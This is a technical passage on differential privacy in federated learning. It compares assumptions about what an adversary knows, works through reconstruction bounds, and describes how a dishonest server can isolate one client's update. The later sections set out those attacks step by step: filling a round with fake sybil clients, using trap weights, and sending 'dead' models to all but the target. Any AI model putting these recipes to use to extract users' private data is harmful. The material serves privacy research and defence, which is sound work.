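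In this respect, the server knows more than Ertan and van Dijk's formal worst-case adversary, which has to search for the target's round. Because of that search, the minimum-noise theorem guarantees the adversary only about half the advantage it would have if it knew the round. A passive server knows the round but may not know the other contributions, so neither adversary is strictly stronger. A server that also learned the other contributions would be stronger than the theorem's adversary.

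Liang and colleagues conclude that client-level differential privacy doesn't directly apply to a curious base station, because the base station knows which clients take part. That is true if the guarantee is meant to hide participation. Differential privacy can still protect what a client sent if the guarantee compares the client's real update with a zero update or with one computed from different data. But the proof must then count the full ε of every round the client joined, without the reduction from sampling.

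### Shuffling and random check-ins

One remedy is the shuffle model, in which each client adds noise to its own message and an intermediary removes the names and mixes the messages before the server sees them. This differs from shuffling training records into batches. Ertan and van Dijk credit Erlingsson and colleagues with the first proof that mixing messages strengthens the privacy provided by the clients' own noise.

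Suppose 1,000 clients each answer a yes-or-no question and flip their answer with probability 25%. If the server can see which answer is Alice's, its best advantage in telling a true yes from a true no is 0.5. After mixing, the server learns only the total number of yes answers. The other 999 clients' random flips give that total a standard deviation of about 14, while Alice's true answer changes the total's average by 0.5. The server's advantage falls to about 0.015, even if it knows everyone else's true answer.

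This protection depends on an honest intermediary and on the other clients adding their noise. It is also harder to use for model updates than for single answers, because each client must randomise a vector with millions of entries. Shuffling would let each phone add less noise, but the phone's message would then have less protection if the intermediary failed.

Balle, Kairouz and colleagues proposed random check-ins in 2020 for systems whose server can't sample clients uniformly. Each client privately picks a random round in which to contact the server. If several clients contact it in the same round, the server picks one at random. The server doesn't have to contact clients or know how many there are, and the privacy gain is similar to that from sampling or shuffling.

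However, random check-ins solve the problem of sampling but don't hide participation from the server, which sees each client connect. They hide it only from people who see just the resulting models. Unless an anonymous channel hides the connection, only the noise in a client's own message protects it against the server. Phones that can train only while charging may also have trouble checking in at a randomly chosen time.

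### Noise that needs no secret

DP-FTRL, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on secret participation. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a training method in which the current model depends on the running total of all updates. If every round receives independent noise, the noise in this total keeps accumulating. DP-FTRL instead correlates the noise across rounds so that much of it cancels.

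The original version arranges the rounds in a tree. With eight rounds, it computes a sum for each round, each pair (1–2, 3–4 and so on), each half (1–4 and 5–8) and all eight, and adds one draw of noise to each sum. The total after seven rounds combines the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three draws of noise instead of seven. A client that takes part in round 3 affects the sums for rounds 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8. The proof accounts for all four sums and assumes that the adversary knows the client took part in round 3.

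With 1,024 rounds, a client that joins once affects 11 sums. Keeping the adversary's strength at 1/σ therefore requires noise draws √11, or about 3.3, times as large as with independent noise. But any running total contains at most ten draws instead of up to 1,024, so its noise is at most √10 × 3.3 ≈ 10.5 times Cσ. With independent noise, it reaches about 32 times Cσ near the end of the run. The client gets the same protection with about a third of the accumulated noise, even though the adversary sees every model and knows when the client took part.

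The guarantee requires either a maximum number of times each client takes part or a minimum gap between its turns, because a phone that joins twice can shift the larger sums by 2C instead of C. A phone can enforce such a gap with a timer, which is much easier than making its participation random and secret. In the English-language Gboard run mentioned earlier, each phone's turns were hundreds of rounds apart.

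In the Gboard deployment of DP-FTRL, the server added the noise, so the proved ε doesn't protect clients from the server. Phones would struggle to add this noise in shares, because it must be correlated across rounds and different phones take part each time. A sealed program on trusted hardware could generate the noise without showing the operator the exact sums. The operator would still see which uploads entered each round, but the DP-FTRL proof already assumes the adversary knows this.

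## Can privacy be proved against an adversary who knows less?

DP-FTRL assumes that the adversary knows when each client took part. Other researchers have instead written the adversary's ignorance into the definition of privacy, hoping to need less noise or none at all. *That which we call private* (2019) warns against confusing this approach with a tighter proof against the same adversary, because some so-called relaxed definitions of differential privacy only calculate the same privacy loss more precisely. A tighter calculation adds no assumption about the adversary, whereas a guarantee that limits the adversary's knowledge holds only if that limit is true.

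### Uncertainty in place of noise

Bhaskar, Bhowmick and colleagues (2011), in *Noiseless Database Privacy*, proposed giving exact answers and relying on what the adversary doesn't know about the data. Let X be all the clients' data, drawn from a probability distribution θ, and let Z be whatever the adversary already knows about them. An algorithm M satisfies noiseless privacy if

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | Xᵢ = a, Z = z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | Xᵢ = b, Z = z] + δ

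for every client i, every set S of outputs and all possible values a, b and z. This looks like differential privacy, but the probabilities now come from the adversary's uncertainty about X, so M can be an ordinary sum without any noise.

*Towards Extending Noiseless Privacy* (2016) assumes the adversary knows the exact records of some fraction of the people. At 100%, its definition becomes ordinary differential privacy. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) also describes differential privacy as this extreme case, and allows a designer to add noise when the data alone aren't uncertain enough.

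Suppose 1,000 phones each send an update of 1 if the owner typed a certain word and 0 if not, and secure aggregation shows the server the exact total. Each owner typed the word with probability 50%, independently of the others. The server subtracts the values it already knows, which leaves the total for Alice's phone and m others. A remaining total of t is t/(m + 1 − t) times as likely if Alice typed the word as if she didn't. If the server knows none of the values, m = 999, and a total of 530 is only 530/470, or about 1.13, times as likely.

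| Other phones whose values the server doesn't know | Best advantage | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.25 | No finite ε |
| 0 | 1 | No finite ε |

In the third row, if Alice typed the word, there is a 1 in 512 chance that the nine other owners did too. The total is then ten, which proves that she typed it. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is far too small to cover an event that common. Gaussian noise with σ = 7 would keep the advantage below 0.06 in every row. Noiseless privacy gives an exact total and protects better than the noise in the first row, but it offers almost no protection in the last two.

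The proof depends most on the assumption that people's values are independent. Suppose a news event determines whether all of the other 999 people type the word or none of them do. Each still has a 50% chance of typing it, and the server still doesn't know anyone's value. But the total can now only be 0, 1, 999 or 1,000, and each of these reveals whether Alice typed the word.

The protection also depends on the 50% probability. If each of the other clients types the word with probability 0.1% instead, their total is usually 0, 1 or 2, and the server's advantage rises to 0.37, even though all 999 values are unknown and independent. Rare words are often the sensitive ones. A real update also has millions of entries, and Ngo and colleagues show that the other clients' updates can't vary enough in every direction to hide any one client's unless there are about as many clients as model weights.

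### Related data and chosen data

If Alice and her nine relatives either all have a hereditary condition or all lack it, their exact total is 10 or 0, so noiseless privacy counts releasing it as a leak about Alice. Coupled-worlds privacy, which Bassily and colleagues proposed in 2013, would allow the release. It requires the real output to be nearly indistinguishable from the output of a simulator that sees everyone's data except Alice's, whenever the data come from a distribution in a chosen class. Here the simulator can work out the exact total from the nine relatives' data, so Alice's own record reveals nothing extra.

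This fits McSherry's distinction between secrets from you and secrets about you, and it separates what the algorithm leaks from what the population already reveals. In the news-event example, the simulator is given data on whether the other 999 people typed the word but not on whether Alice did, so the exact total correctly fails the test. The designer still has to choose a class of distributions that includes the adversary's actual uncertainty.

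In the blog post *Differential privacy under partial knowledge*, Damien Desfontaines describes a further attempt, made with three co-authors, to repair these definitions. They found that both earlier approaches can go wrong when the adversary's knowledge is correlated with the secret. For example, an adversary who knows that one of Alice's relatives has the condition already knows that she has it too. This adversary learns nothing from the release, so a definition that measures only what the adversary learns can rate it as weaker than one who started with no information. They fix this by specifying separately what the adversary knows and what it wants to find out.

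They also distinguish passive adversaries, who know some of the records, from active ones, who can choose them. The distinction makes no difference in ordinary differential privacy, which has to cover every possible dataset. Nor does it matter for a plain sum, because adversaries can subtract a contribution they know, whether or not they chose it.

Whether the adversary is passive or active matters if the server publishes a count only when it reaches a threshold of, say, 20. The threshold protects the few people who typed a rare word from a passive adversary, who will usually see no count for that word. An active adversary can register 20 fake phones that each report the word, wait for the count to appear and subtract 20. Desfontaines notes that researchers used a similar method to defeat a threshold in Facebook's advertising system.

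Composition is also a problem, because two exact sums that are each private under these definitions can together reveal Alice's contribution, as the example with and without her phone showed. Desfontaines et al. found that composition is more promising for databases that constantly receive new records, because new data can renew the adversary's uncertainty. A keyboard collects new text between rounds, but a hospital may train on the same scans a hundred times.

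An adversary can also know everyone else's data but not exactly what signal to look for. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) replaces the optimal adversary with one that uses a generalised likelihood ratio test, a standard method for signals whose exact form is unknown. At a signal strength of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the paper reports that ε falls from 0.95 to 0.37. (The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives about 1.7 for the optimal adversary, so these figures aren't comparable with others in the literature.)

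The effect is easy to check in one dimension. An attacker who knows that the target would shift a result upwards by half a standard deviation has an advantage of 0.20. One who doesn't know whether the shift would be up or down can only look for unusually large results of either sign, and has an advantage of 0.06. If the direction leaks, the advantage returns to 0.20.

### PAC privacy

Probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy also assumes that the data are uncertain, but it still adds noise and sets the amount by simulation. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines it as a game. A user draws a dataset X from a distribution D and gives the adversary the algorithm's output M(X). The adversary knows D and M and tries to infer something about X, such as one person's record or the list of participants. The algorithm is private if no adversary can succeed with more than a stated probability.

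The bound on success comes from mutual information, the average amount that the output reveals about X. If p₀ is the best success rate without the output and p is the rate with it, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; M(X)).

For example, suppose an attacker must pick the right record out of 100 equally likely candidates, so p₀ is 1%. If the mutual information is 1, p can be at most 36%. When the dataset contains 50 independent records and the algorithm treats them alike, Xiao and Devadas obtain a stricter limit of 6% for any one record, because the total leakage is spread across all 50. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) also emphasises that one limit on mutual information covers every kind of attack.

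Xiao and Devadas set the noise for a deterministic algorithm as follows:

1. Draw many datasets from D, run the algorithm on each one and record the outputs.
2. Calculate the covariance of the outputs, and from it the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently of one another to first order. Call the standard deviations along these directions s₁, s₂, …, s_d.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance sᵢ(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d) along direction i. This keeps the mutual information at or below ½.

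The full procedure adds a safety margin for errors in estimating the covariance. It doesn't require analysing how the algorithm works or finding the largest effect one record could have on the output, which is often the hardest part of a differential privacy proof.

PAC privacy can also require much less noise than differential privacy. Suppose a model has a million weights, but its simulated outputs vary in only ten directions, with a standard deviation of C in each. The PAC noise vector is then about 10C long. Differential privacy with σ = 1 adds noise in every direction, so its noise vector is about 1,000C long.

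However, a limit of ½ is weak. If a client has a 50% chance of being in the dataset, the inequality allows an attacker to guess correctly whether the client is in it about 95% of the time. Lowering this to 73%, the most that ε = 1 allows, would require a mutual information limit of about 0.11.

### What happens to an unusual client

An average over the population gives little information about unusual people. Suppose each round samples 1,000 phones at random from a very large population, and one phone in a million contains a certain word. Each phone with the word adds 1 to a weight that is otherwise zero, and the server releases only this weight. The simulated sums have a variance of about 0.001, so the method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

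Alice's phone contains the word. If she takes part, the sum rises by more than 30 standard deviations of the noise. An adversary who knows that she uses the word can therefore be almost certain whether she was in the round. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because a randomly drawn client almost never has the word and the average leakage is tiny.

Using a fixed pool of clients gives Alice better protection. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 phones, only hers has the word, and the server secretly draws half of them. The sum is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The method adds noise with the same standard deviation, and the adversary can be right about Alice at most 84% of the time. A lower limit on mutual information would reduce that percentage.

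*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), a database system built on PAC privacy, uses this kind of design. It prepares many subsets of the records and puts every record in exactly half of them, so that the guarantee covers all records at once. The choice of subset has to stay secret, but a federated server normally knows which clients took part. The same design in federated learning would therefore protect clients from outsiders but not from the server.

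The need for simulations is a second obstacle. In Xiao and Devadas's analysis, the estimation error is small only when there are many more simulated runs than output entries. A model with a million weights would need millions of simulated training runs, and under secure aggregation the server doesn't have the clients' data to run them on. Recent work is mostly about releasing smaller outputs, such as database answers and model predictions.

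Other researchers are working on how to choose the noise and how to check that it was added. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) searches for noise that leaves enough uncertainty about the data after the release. *PAC to the Future* (2026) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. These proofs would help clients who don't trust the operator to add the noise, but they can't show that D describes the real population or that the adversary knows no more than D.

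Xiao and Devadas do allow for a better-informed adversary. The designer replaces the mutual information and the prior success rate with their values given the extra knowledge, but must know in advance what that knowledge might be. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions of this kind "very brittle" because a future release of information can invalidate them. It also objects that protecting some people less than others raises ethical questions. The paper does not name PAC privacy in either criticism, but Alice's rare word is an example of both.

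### The same knowledge, a harder goal

A designer can instead assume that the adversary knows everyone else's data, and require only that it fail at a task harder than inferring membership, such as reconstructing a person's data. This makes sense when membership isn't secret. If everyone knows that Alice uses a certain social network, a model trained on its users' private photos harms her only if it reveals what is in hers.

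Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, called this property reconstruction robustness. The adversary knows every record but the target's, along with a prior distribution from which the target was drawn. Let κ be the success rate of the best guess made without seeing the output, where "success" can mean an exact match or anything close enough to cause harm. With δ = 0, no attack can succeed with probability above

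κ · e^ε.

If the algorithm had used a default record in place of the target's, its output would contain nothing about the target, and the attack would succeed with probability at most κ. Using the real record makes any output at most e^ε times as likely, so the attack succeeds with probability at most e^ε κ.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) sharpened this bound to e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/κ), which amounts to multiplying the prior odds by e^ε. For membership, κ is ½. At ε = 8, an attacker can be right at most 99.97% of the time about membership, but only 23% of the time about the four digits of a number plate, which have 10,000 equally likely values. The digits are harder to guess because finding them takes about 13 bits of information, while settling membership takes one.

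Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, obtained tighter bounds by using the algorithm's noise directly instead of its ε. In terms of the trade-off curve f introduced earlier, the greatest possible success rate is 1 − f(κ). When every record takes part in every round, this equals

Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ),

where μ is the strength of the worst-case adversary's signal over the whole run. Kaissis and colleagues also used the hypothesis-testing view of differential privacy to derive reconstruction bounds in 2023.

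The last three columns of the table apply this formula at δ = 10⁻⁵. The membership column instead gives the exact limit for guessing between "present" and "absent" when both are equally likely, Φ(μ/2), which is lower than the formula's bound for κ = ½. The test accuracies are those Hayes and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. They trained only the last layer of a network already trained to recognise other images. Without privacy, the network reached 93.9%.

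| ε | Test accuracy | Membership, two options | Ten candidates | Four-digit number | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 55% | 16% | 0.03% | 1 in 200 million |
| 10 | 89.1% | 84% | 76% | 4% | 1 in 31,000 |
| 100 | 91.3% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The strongest argument for accepting a large ε is that at ε = 10, the model is 27 percentage points more accurate than at ε = 1, and an attacker who knows all the other records still has little chance of recovering a nine-digit number. The four-digit number is less safe, since a 4% chance of recovering it is about 430 times the chance of guessing it blind. If 6,500 clients each had such a number, the bound would allow an attacker to recover about 280 of them on average.

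The table also shows how much the attacker's chance of success depends on the prior. An attacker who can narrow the plate down to ten candidates, perhaps from the car's model and the owner's town, could be right 76% of the time at ε = 10 instead of 4%. Balle and colleagues proved that if an algorithm resists exact reconstruction strongly enough for every prior with only two candidates, it must also satisfy differential privacy. Reconstruction is therefore easier to prevent only as long as the adversary is unsure about the target.

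For a client with thousands of messages, what the adversary is assumed to be trying to recover matters as much as the prior. Recovering everything on a phone is extremely hard, but exposing a single password or diagnosis could cause most of the harm, so κ has to describe whichever important secret is easiest to recover.

Even for a fixed prior, ε doesn't determine the reconstruction risk. With ten candidates, ε = 4 and 100 rounds, Hayes and colleagues found a bound of about 0.35 when nearly every record took part in each round, and about 0.20 when 1% did. Their best attacks succeeded at rates of about 0.32 and 0.15, so these bounds are close to what an attacker can actually achieve. (The lower figure relies on the adversary not knowing when the target took part, so it wouldn't apply to an ordinary federated server.)

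Attacks that ignore what the adversary already knows can make a large ε look much safer than it is. When Hayes and colleagues tried to reconstruct images pixel by pixel from all the noisy gradients, the attack began to work only at ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. An attack that compared ten candidate images with the same kind of gradients came close to the proved bound at ε = 1. Swanberg and colleagues note that models with ε as high as a billion have withstood the leading reconstruction attacks, and warn that a better attack could easily overturn such evidence.

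### When a partial picture is harmful

A bound on exact matches doesn't rule out the reconstruction of a blurred but recognisable photograph, so Bourne and Allison (2026) bounded the average reconstruction error in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. Their adversary knows all the other records and the distribution from which the target came, and sees every noisy update.

Bourne and Allison divide the adversary's error by the error of someone who ignores the training process and always guesses the average image. A ratio of 1 means training revealed nothing useful, and 0 means perfect reconstruction. If an image consisted of m independent, equally variable Gaussian features and training revealed γ bits about it, the ratio would be at least 2^(−γ/m). Ten bits could halve the error for an image with ten features but reduce it by less than 1% for one with a thousand. Real images are more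 predictable than these idealized ones, so Bourne and Allison estimate the images' uncertainty from a sample and include a margin for sampling error.

At ε = 8, their lower bounds on the ratio were between 0.68 and 0.75 on four image datasets, measured in pixels. For CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the bound was still 0.51 at ε = 16. The private model was 96.1% accurate at that ε, one percentage point below the model without privacy. A bound based on visual similarity was 0.59.

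These are strong results against an adversary who knows so much, but a ratio of 0.51 means the adversary could still produce a picture with about half the error of the average face, which might well be enough to recognise someone. The guarantee is also an average over the population, and some individual images in Bourne and Allison's own attacks had errors below the bound.

Privacy proofs can also relax the assumption that the adversary knows the other records. *Attaxonomy* (2024) extends reconstruction robustness to an adversary who knows only the distribution of the data, and uses Israel's release of a national birth dataset as a case study. The paper argues that the standard adversary is far too strong to guide the choice of ε in many real deployments. The weaker adversary gives policymakers a more realistic estimate of risk, but it reintroduces the assumption about other people's data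 that Balle and colleagues avoided.

### Honest risk or silent failure

People who favour assuming a weaker adversary reasonably object to current practice. A formal guarantee with ε = 10 rules out very little about membership, yet organisations release models with such values because stronger privacy would make the models much less useful. A statement that an attacker has at most a 4% chance of recovering a four-digit number is easier to judge than ε = 10. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that planning for the worst case is natural when the consequences would be immense, but that people often prefer to plan for the most likely outcome.

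Opponents reply that nobody can check what an adversary knows. If the assumption is wrong, the software still runs normally, the reported ε stays the same and no audit detects the error. Desfontaines began this research hoping to make differential privacy's assumptions more realistic, but concluded that they are necessary and that weakening them "is dangerous, costs a lot, and doesn't buy much".

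This criticism is much more damaging to noiseless privacy than to reconstruction bounds. If the server learns the other 999 values in the word-count example, Alice loses all her protection, because there is no noise. PAC privacy keeps its noise when the assumption fails, but that noise may be far too small to protect an unusual client.

A reconstruction bound rests on noise that already hides each record from an adversary who knows all the others. If the attacker knows more about Alice than the designer assumed, her protection weakens, and the same formula shows by how much. At ε = 10, the bound on the attacker's chance of reconstructing her record rises from 4% with 10,000 candidates to 76% with ten. Designers can publish the bound for the whole range of priors alongside ε, so that readers don't have to accept a single guess about what the attacker knows. But ε = 10 is still unsafe for people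 whose secrets are easy to guess, and a designer who chose it by assuming 10,000 candidates can't add more noise once the model is public.

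## Can a real server obtain worst-case knowledge?

A server that follows the protocol may never learn K, the sum of everyone's contributions except the target's, but a server that cheats can obtain it by persuading the other clients to hand over their updates, replacing those clients with fake ones, or sending them a model that makes their updates zero. The harm to the target depends mainly on who adds the noise.

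### When all the other clients help the server

Secure aggregation can't protect a client if all the other participants help the server, because the server can then subtract their updates from the sum. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, since all the server needs from the protocol is the sum it's meant to provide.

*Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (Zheng, Lai and colleagues, 2022) proves that its protocol protects honest clients when the server colludes with some of the other clients. The colluding clients can reveal the masks they share with an honest client, but the masks that client shares with other honest clients still hide its update. If only one client is honest, no such masks remain. The paper excludes this case as "hardly realistic" because clients are numerous and geographically spread out.

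That is reasonable for thousands of strangers with phones, but the number of colluders needed depends on how the server forms its sums. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the clients into groups and summing each group separately. With 1,000 clients in groups of 50, isolating one client takes 49 colluders instead of 999.

### Filling a round with fake clients

A server doesn't have to recruit real people as colluders if it controls who can join. It can create sybil clients, which are fake clients under its control, and select them together with the target. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, used this to attack systems that combine secure aggregation with noise shared among the clients. Their server cheats in only a few rounds, so it can still train a useful model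 in the others. With M participants, a dishonest round goes like this:

1. The server selects the target and M − 1 sybils.
2. It sends out a model with "trap weights", set so that each neuron in one layer responds to only a few training examples.
3. The target computes its gradient, clips it, adds its small share of the noise and sends the masked result.
4. The sybils send zeros and add no noise.
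5. The server receives a sum that contains only the target's gradient and the target's share of the noise, and extracts training examples from it.

The extraction is simple if only one example x activates a neuron. The neuron computes w·x + b, so the gradient of its weights w is rx and the gradient of its bias b is r, where r is the error signal. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. If several examples activate the neuron, the division gives a blend of them, but the trap weights make this less common.

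Boenisch and colleagues tested rounds with 50 participants, each holding 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They varied the number of sybils and counted how many of the target's photographs the server could extract individually.

| Honest clients, including the target | Photographs extracted individually |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

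(The paper's text gives 95% for the first row.) The server therefore doesn't need to replace every other client. With 40 sybils and nine honest clients besides the target, it could still extract two in five photographs.

The extracted photographs are noisy, but the server can remove much of the noise by grouping similar-looking results and averaging each group. In a batch of 100 photographs, trap weights let it extract the same photograph from up to 70 of the layer's 1,000 neurons, with different noise each time. The attack also worked on film reviews, where the server matched each noisy word vector to the nearest word in the vocabulary. This sometimes failed when the model already classified a review correctly and the gradient was tiny.

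Clipping doesn't prevent the attack, because it limits the length of a layer's whole gradient and not the size of each part. A malicious server can design a model in which a few neurons have large gradients and the rest have almost none. The whole gradient then stays within the clipping bound, and the few large gradients stand out from the noise.

The main image experiments used a noise multiplier of only 0.1. Even with 100 honest clients, the worst-case adversary would have had a strength of 10 in a single round, so the formal guarantee was already weak without sybils. The experiments show that reconstruction works, but not how sybils affect a guarantee that was strong to begin with.

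### What sybils do to the noise

Suppose 100 clients each add a hundredth of the noise variance, and the total noise has standard deviation Cσ. If 99 of the clients are sybils that add no noise, only the target's share remains, with standard deviation Cσ/10.

At σ = 1, this raises the worst-case adversary's strength from 1 to 10 and its best advantage from 0.38 to almost 1. The table shows the effect of fewer sybils, assuming the server also knows what the remaining honest clients contributed. The last column is for one round with δ = 10⁻⁵.

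| Sybils among 100 clients | Noise multiplier left | Best advantage | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| 90 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 18 |
| 99 | 0.10 | Almost 1 | 92 |

Larger rounds make an isolated client more vulnerable, because each client's share of the noise is smaller. If 6,500 honest phones shared noise with σ = 7, the worst-case adversary's advantage would be below 0.06. But an honest phone in a round with 6,499 sybils would have a noise multiplier of only 0.09, and the server could detect its contribution almost every time.

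Requiring every client to prove that it added its share of the noise wouldn't solve this. Boenisch and colleagues point out that the server knows what its own sybils sent, so it can subtract their noise as well as their gradients.

If a trusted component adds all the noise, the guarantee holds even though the server can fill the round with 99 sybils and work out K, because the proof already assumes that the adversary knows K. At σ = 1, the adversary's best advantage therefore stays at 0.38.

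This doesn't help if the server that adds the noise is also the attacker, because a malicious server can leave the noise out.

### Sending different models to different clients

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a server can isolate a client without sybils. Secure aggregation hides the clients' updates, but clients compute them from a model the server sends. By choosing that model, the server partly controls what goes into the sum.

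Many neural networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a layer's weights are all zero and its bias is negative, the layer outputs zero for any input. Small changes to its weights don't change that output, so its gradient is zero. The server sends a model with such "dead" layers to every client except the target, which gets the normal model. The sum of the gradients is then the target's gradient, however many clients take part in the round.

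The attack also works with FedAvg. Clients that receive the dead model can't improve it, so they return it unchanged. The server subtracts these known copies from the sum and is left with the target's locally trained model.

In both versions, the other clients are real and still add their shares of the noise, which is why Boenisch and colleagues chose sybils. Sending different models lets the server learn K but doesn't reduce the noise, so at σ = 1 the best advantage remains 0.38. It would rise to 0.46 if a third of the clients also colluded with the server and left out their noise. Even with all the noise, the server knows that anything it learns from the sum comes from the target, so the target is no longer hidden among the other clients.

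Pasquini and colleagues also designed a less conspicuous version that manipulates just two of the model's weights to test whether the target's batch contains a particular image. The server trains the target's copy so that these weights get a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains the image, and it sets the weights to zero in everyone else's copy. If their summed gradient is non-zero, the target probably has the image.

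The tests used three image datasets, without noise, and 50 different images in each case. The attack never missed an image that was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 and above 96% in the worst configuration. The errors were false alarms, usually caused by similar-looking images. Complete noise would limit this attack too, because the limit set by 1/σ applies to any test of whether the target was present in one round.

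A server can also learn individual updates by sending everyone the same model repeatedly. Pasquini and colleagues describe earlier work by Lam and others in which clients compute their gradients from the same data each time, while the set of participants changes. Each round's sum then gives the server one linear equation, and with enough different equations it can solve for each client's update. This extends the example in which Alice's phone missed one round. The attack is unlikely to work on a large phone system, because most phones take part only rarely. It is also unlikely to work on a group of hospitals that all join every round, because each round produces the same equation.

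### How feasible are these attacks?

A server's operator normally controls which clients enrol. Boenisch and colleagues cite a project in which Google researchers added 189 sybil devices to Gboard's training system alongside real users. That is far fewer than the 6,500 participants in a typical Gboard round, so an attacker would need either thousands more or a smaller round. Neither seems hard for the operator to arrange, unless someone independent checks that the clients are real.

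The operator may also be able to pick out a particular person. Suliman, Leith and Halimi, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, intercepted messages between Gboard on an Android phone and Google's servers. The messages that assigned the phone to a training population included device identifiers and a token linked to the user's Google account. They also found a way for the server to make a phone run a computation on local data and return the result without aggregation. They did not show that Google had used these capabilities to target anyone.

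Boenisch and colleagues cite research suggesting that two or three employees are often enough to approve a change to a company's code. A few insiders could therefore run the attack even if the company as a whole isn't malicious. They could do it in a handful of rounds while the rest of the training continued normally.

Whether clients would notice depends on the attack. A client that receives a dead model can see that its gradient is zero and refuse to continue. If all the non-target clients did this, too few would remain for the server to complete the sum. The target couldn't detect the attack, because its model looks normal. The version that changes two weights is much harder to detect, since ordinary gradients also contain many zeros. Sybils could be harder still to detect, because they can train on real data and send ordinary-looking updates that the server later subtracts.

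Small groups of hospitals and large populations of phones have different weaknesses. Hospitals usually know their partners, so a server would struggle to invent four fake ones. But if four out of five hospitals share their updates, the fifth's can be recovered by subtracting them from the exact sum. With only two hospitals, each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own. Millions of phone users are very unlikely to collude, but none of them can check whether the other phones in a round exist. A server can also attack either group by sending different models to different participants.

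### Checking clients and models

Authentication is the obvious defence against sybils. Secure aggregation already relies on a public key infrastructure, which lets clients check whose cryptographic key is whose. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is enough to rule out simple sybil attacks. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, objects that the infrastructure gets messages to the right recipient but doesn't show that the recipient is trustworthy.

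Gilbert's objection is convincing when the server's operator decides who gets a key. Boenisch and colleagues note that the operator could register its sybils before training starts. Authentication therefore helps only if an independent party verifies that each key belongs to a separate, real client. This is realistic for hospitals, but for phones it would require something like a check by the manufacturer, and even a real phone can belong to the attacker.

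Clients can more easily check that they all have the same model. Each client can sign a fingerprint of its model, which the server passes on to the others, and clients stop if the fingerprints differ. The signatures prevent the server from altering the fingerprints. This sometimes requires an extra round of communication, which is inconvenient when phones keep going offline.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a version without the extra round, in which clients compute their masks from both their shared secrets and the model they received. In the earlier masking example, Ana and Ben would both calculate 31 if they received the same model. If the server sends Ben a different model, he might calculate 77. Ana then adds 31 and Ben subtracts 77, so the masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total.

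*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends checking that clients have the same model. This prevents the server from giving one client a different model, but not from sending the same manipulated model to everyone. The check also doesn't prevent sybil attacks, since the target and the sybils can all hold the same model. It doesn't suit asynchronous training either, because clients deliberately work on different versions of the model.

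### Making each client add more noise

Clients can protect themselves against sybils by adding more noise than an equal share. If a designer is confident that at least h of the n clients are honest, each client can add noise with variance (Cσ)²/h. The honest clients then provide all the noise needed, whatever the others do. With 100 clients and h = 50, the total noise in a fully honest round has a standard deviation about 1.4 times what is necessary. With h = 1, every client adds the full amount, as in the local model, and the standard deviation of the total is ten times what is necessary.

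Assuming a higher number of honest clients, h, lets each client add less noise, but a server that controls enrolment also controls how many clients are honest. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people who don't trust the server should either add enough noise to protect themselves or not take part.

In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds independent noise to its gradient, then splits the result into shares for several servers so that no single server can read it. The security analysis assumes limited collusion and excludes active attackers, but each client's own noise would remain even if those assumptions failed.

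However, the noise in this design is scaled to the gradient of one training example, so it hides one example rather than everything a client holds. Wei and colleagues also tested it only on a simple regression problem with two input variables and 10,000 artificial data points. That test is weak evidence of how well a model with millions of weights could learn with so much noise.

### Moving the noise into sealed hardware

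In 2024, Daly and colleagues named verifying a server's differential privacy guarantee as one of the main open challenges in federated learning. Phones could hide their updates from Google's server with secure aggregation, but they couldn't check that the server was adding the promised noise. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026, where a program in sealed hardware trains the model and adds the noise, phones can check the program before they upload anything:

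1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in sealed hardware.
2. It checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy, which contains the exact program that may process the data.
3. It encrypts its training data, binds them to that policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to sealed hardware running the approved program.

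This design removes the conditions that the earlier attacks need. Fake phones could still upload data, but they wouldn't reduce the noise, because the program adds all of it. The server can't send a phone a dead model, because phones no longer compute gradients. So an operator who knew every upload except the target's would have the worst-case adversary's knowledge but would still face the full noise.

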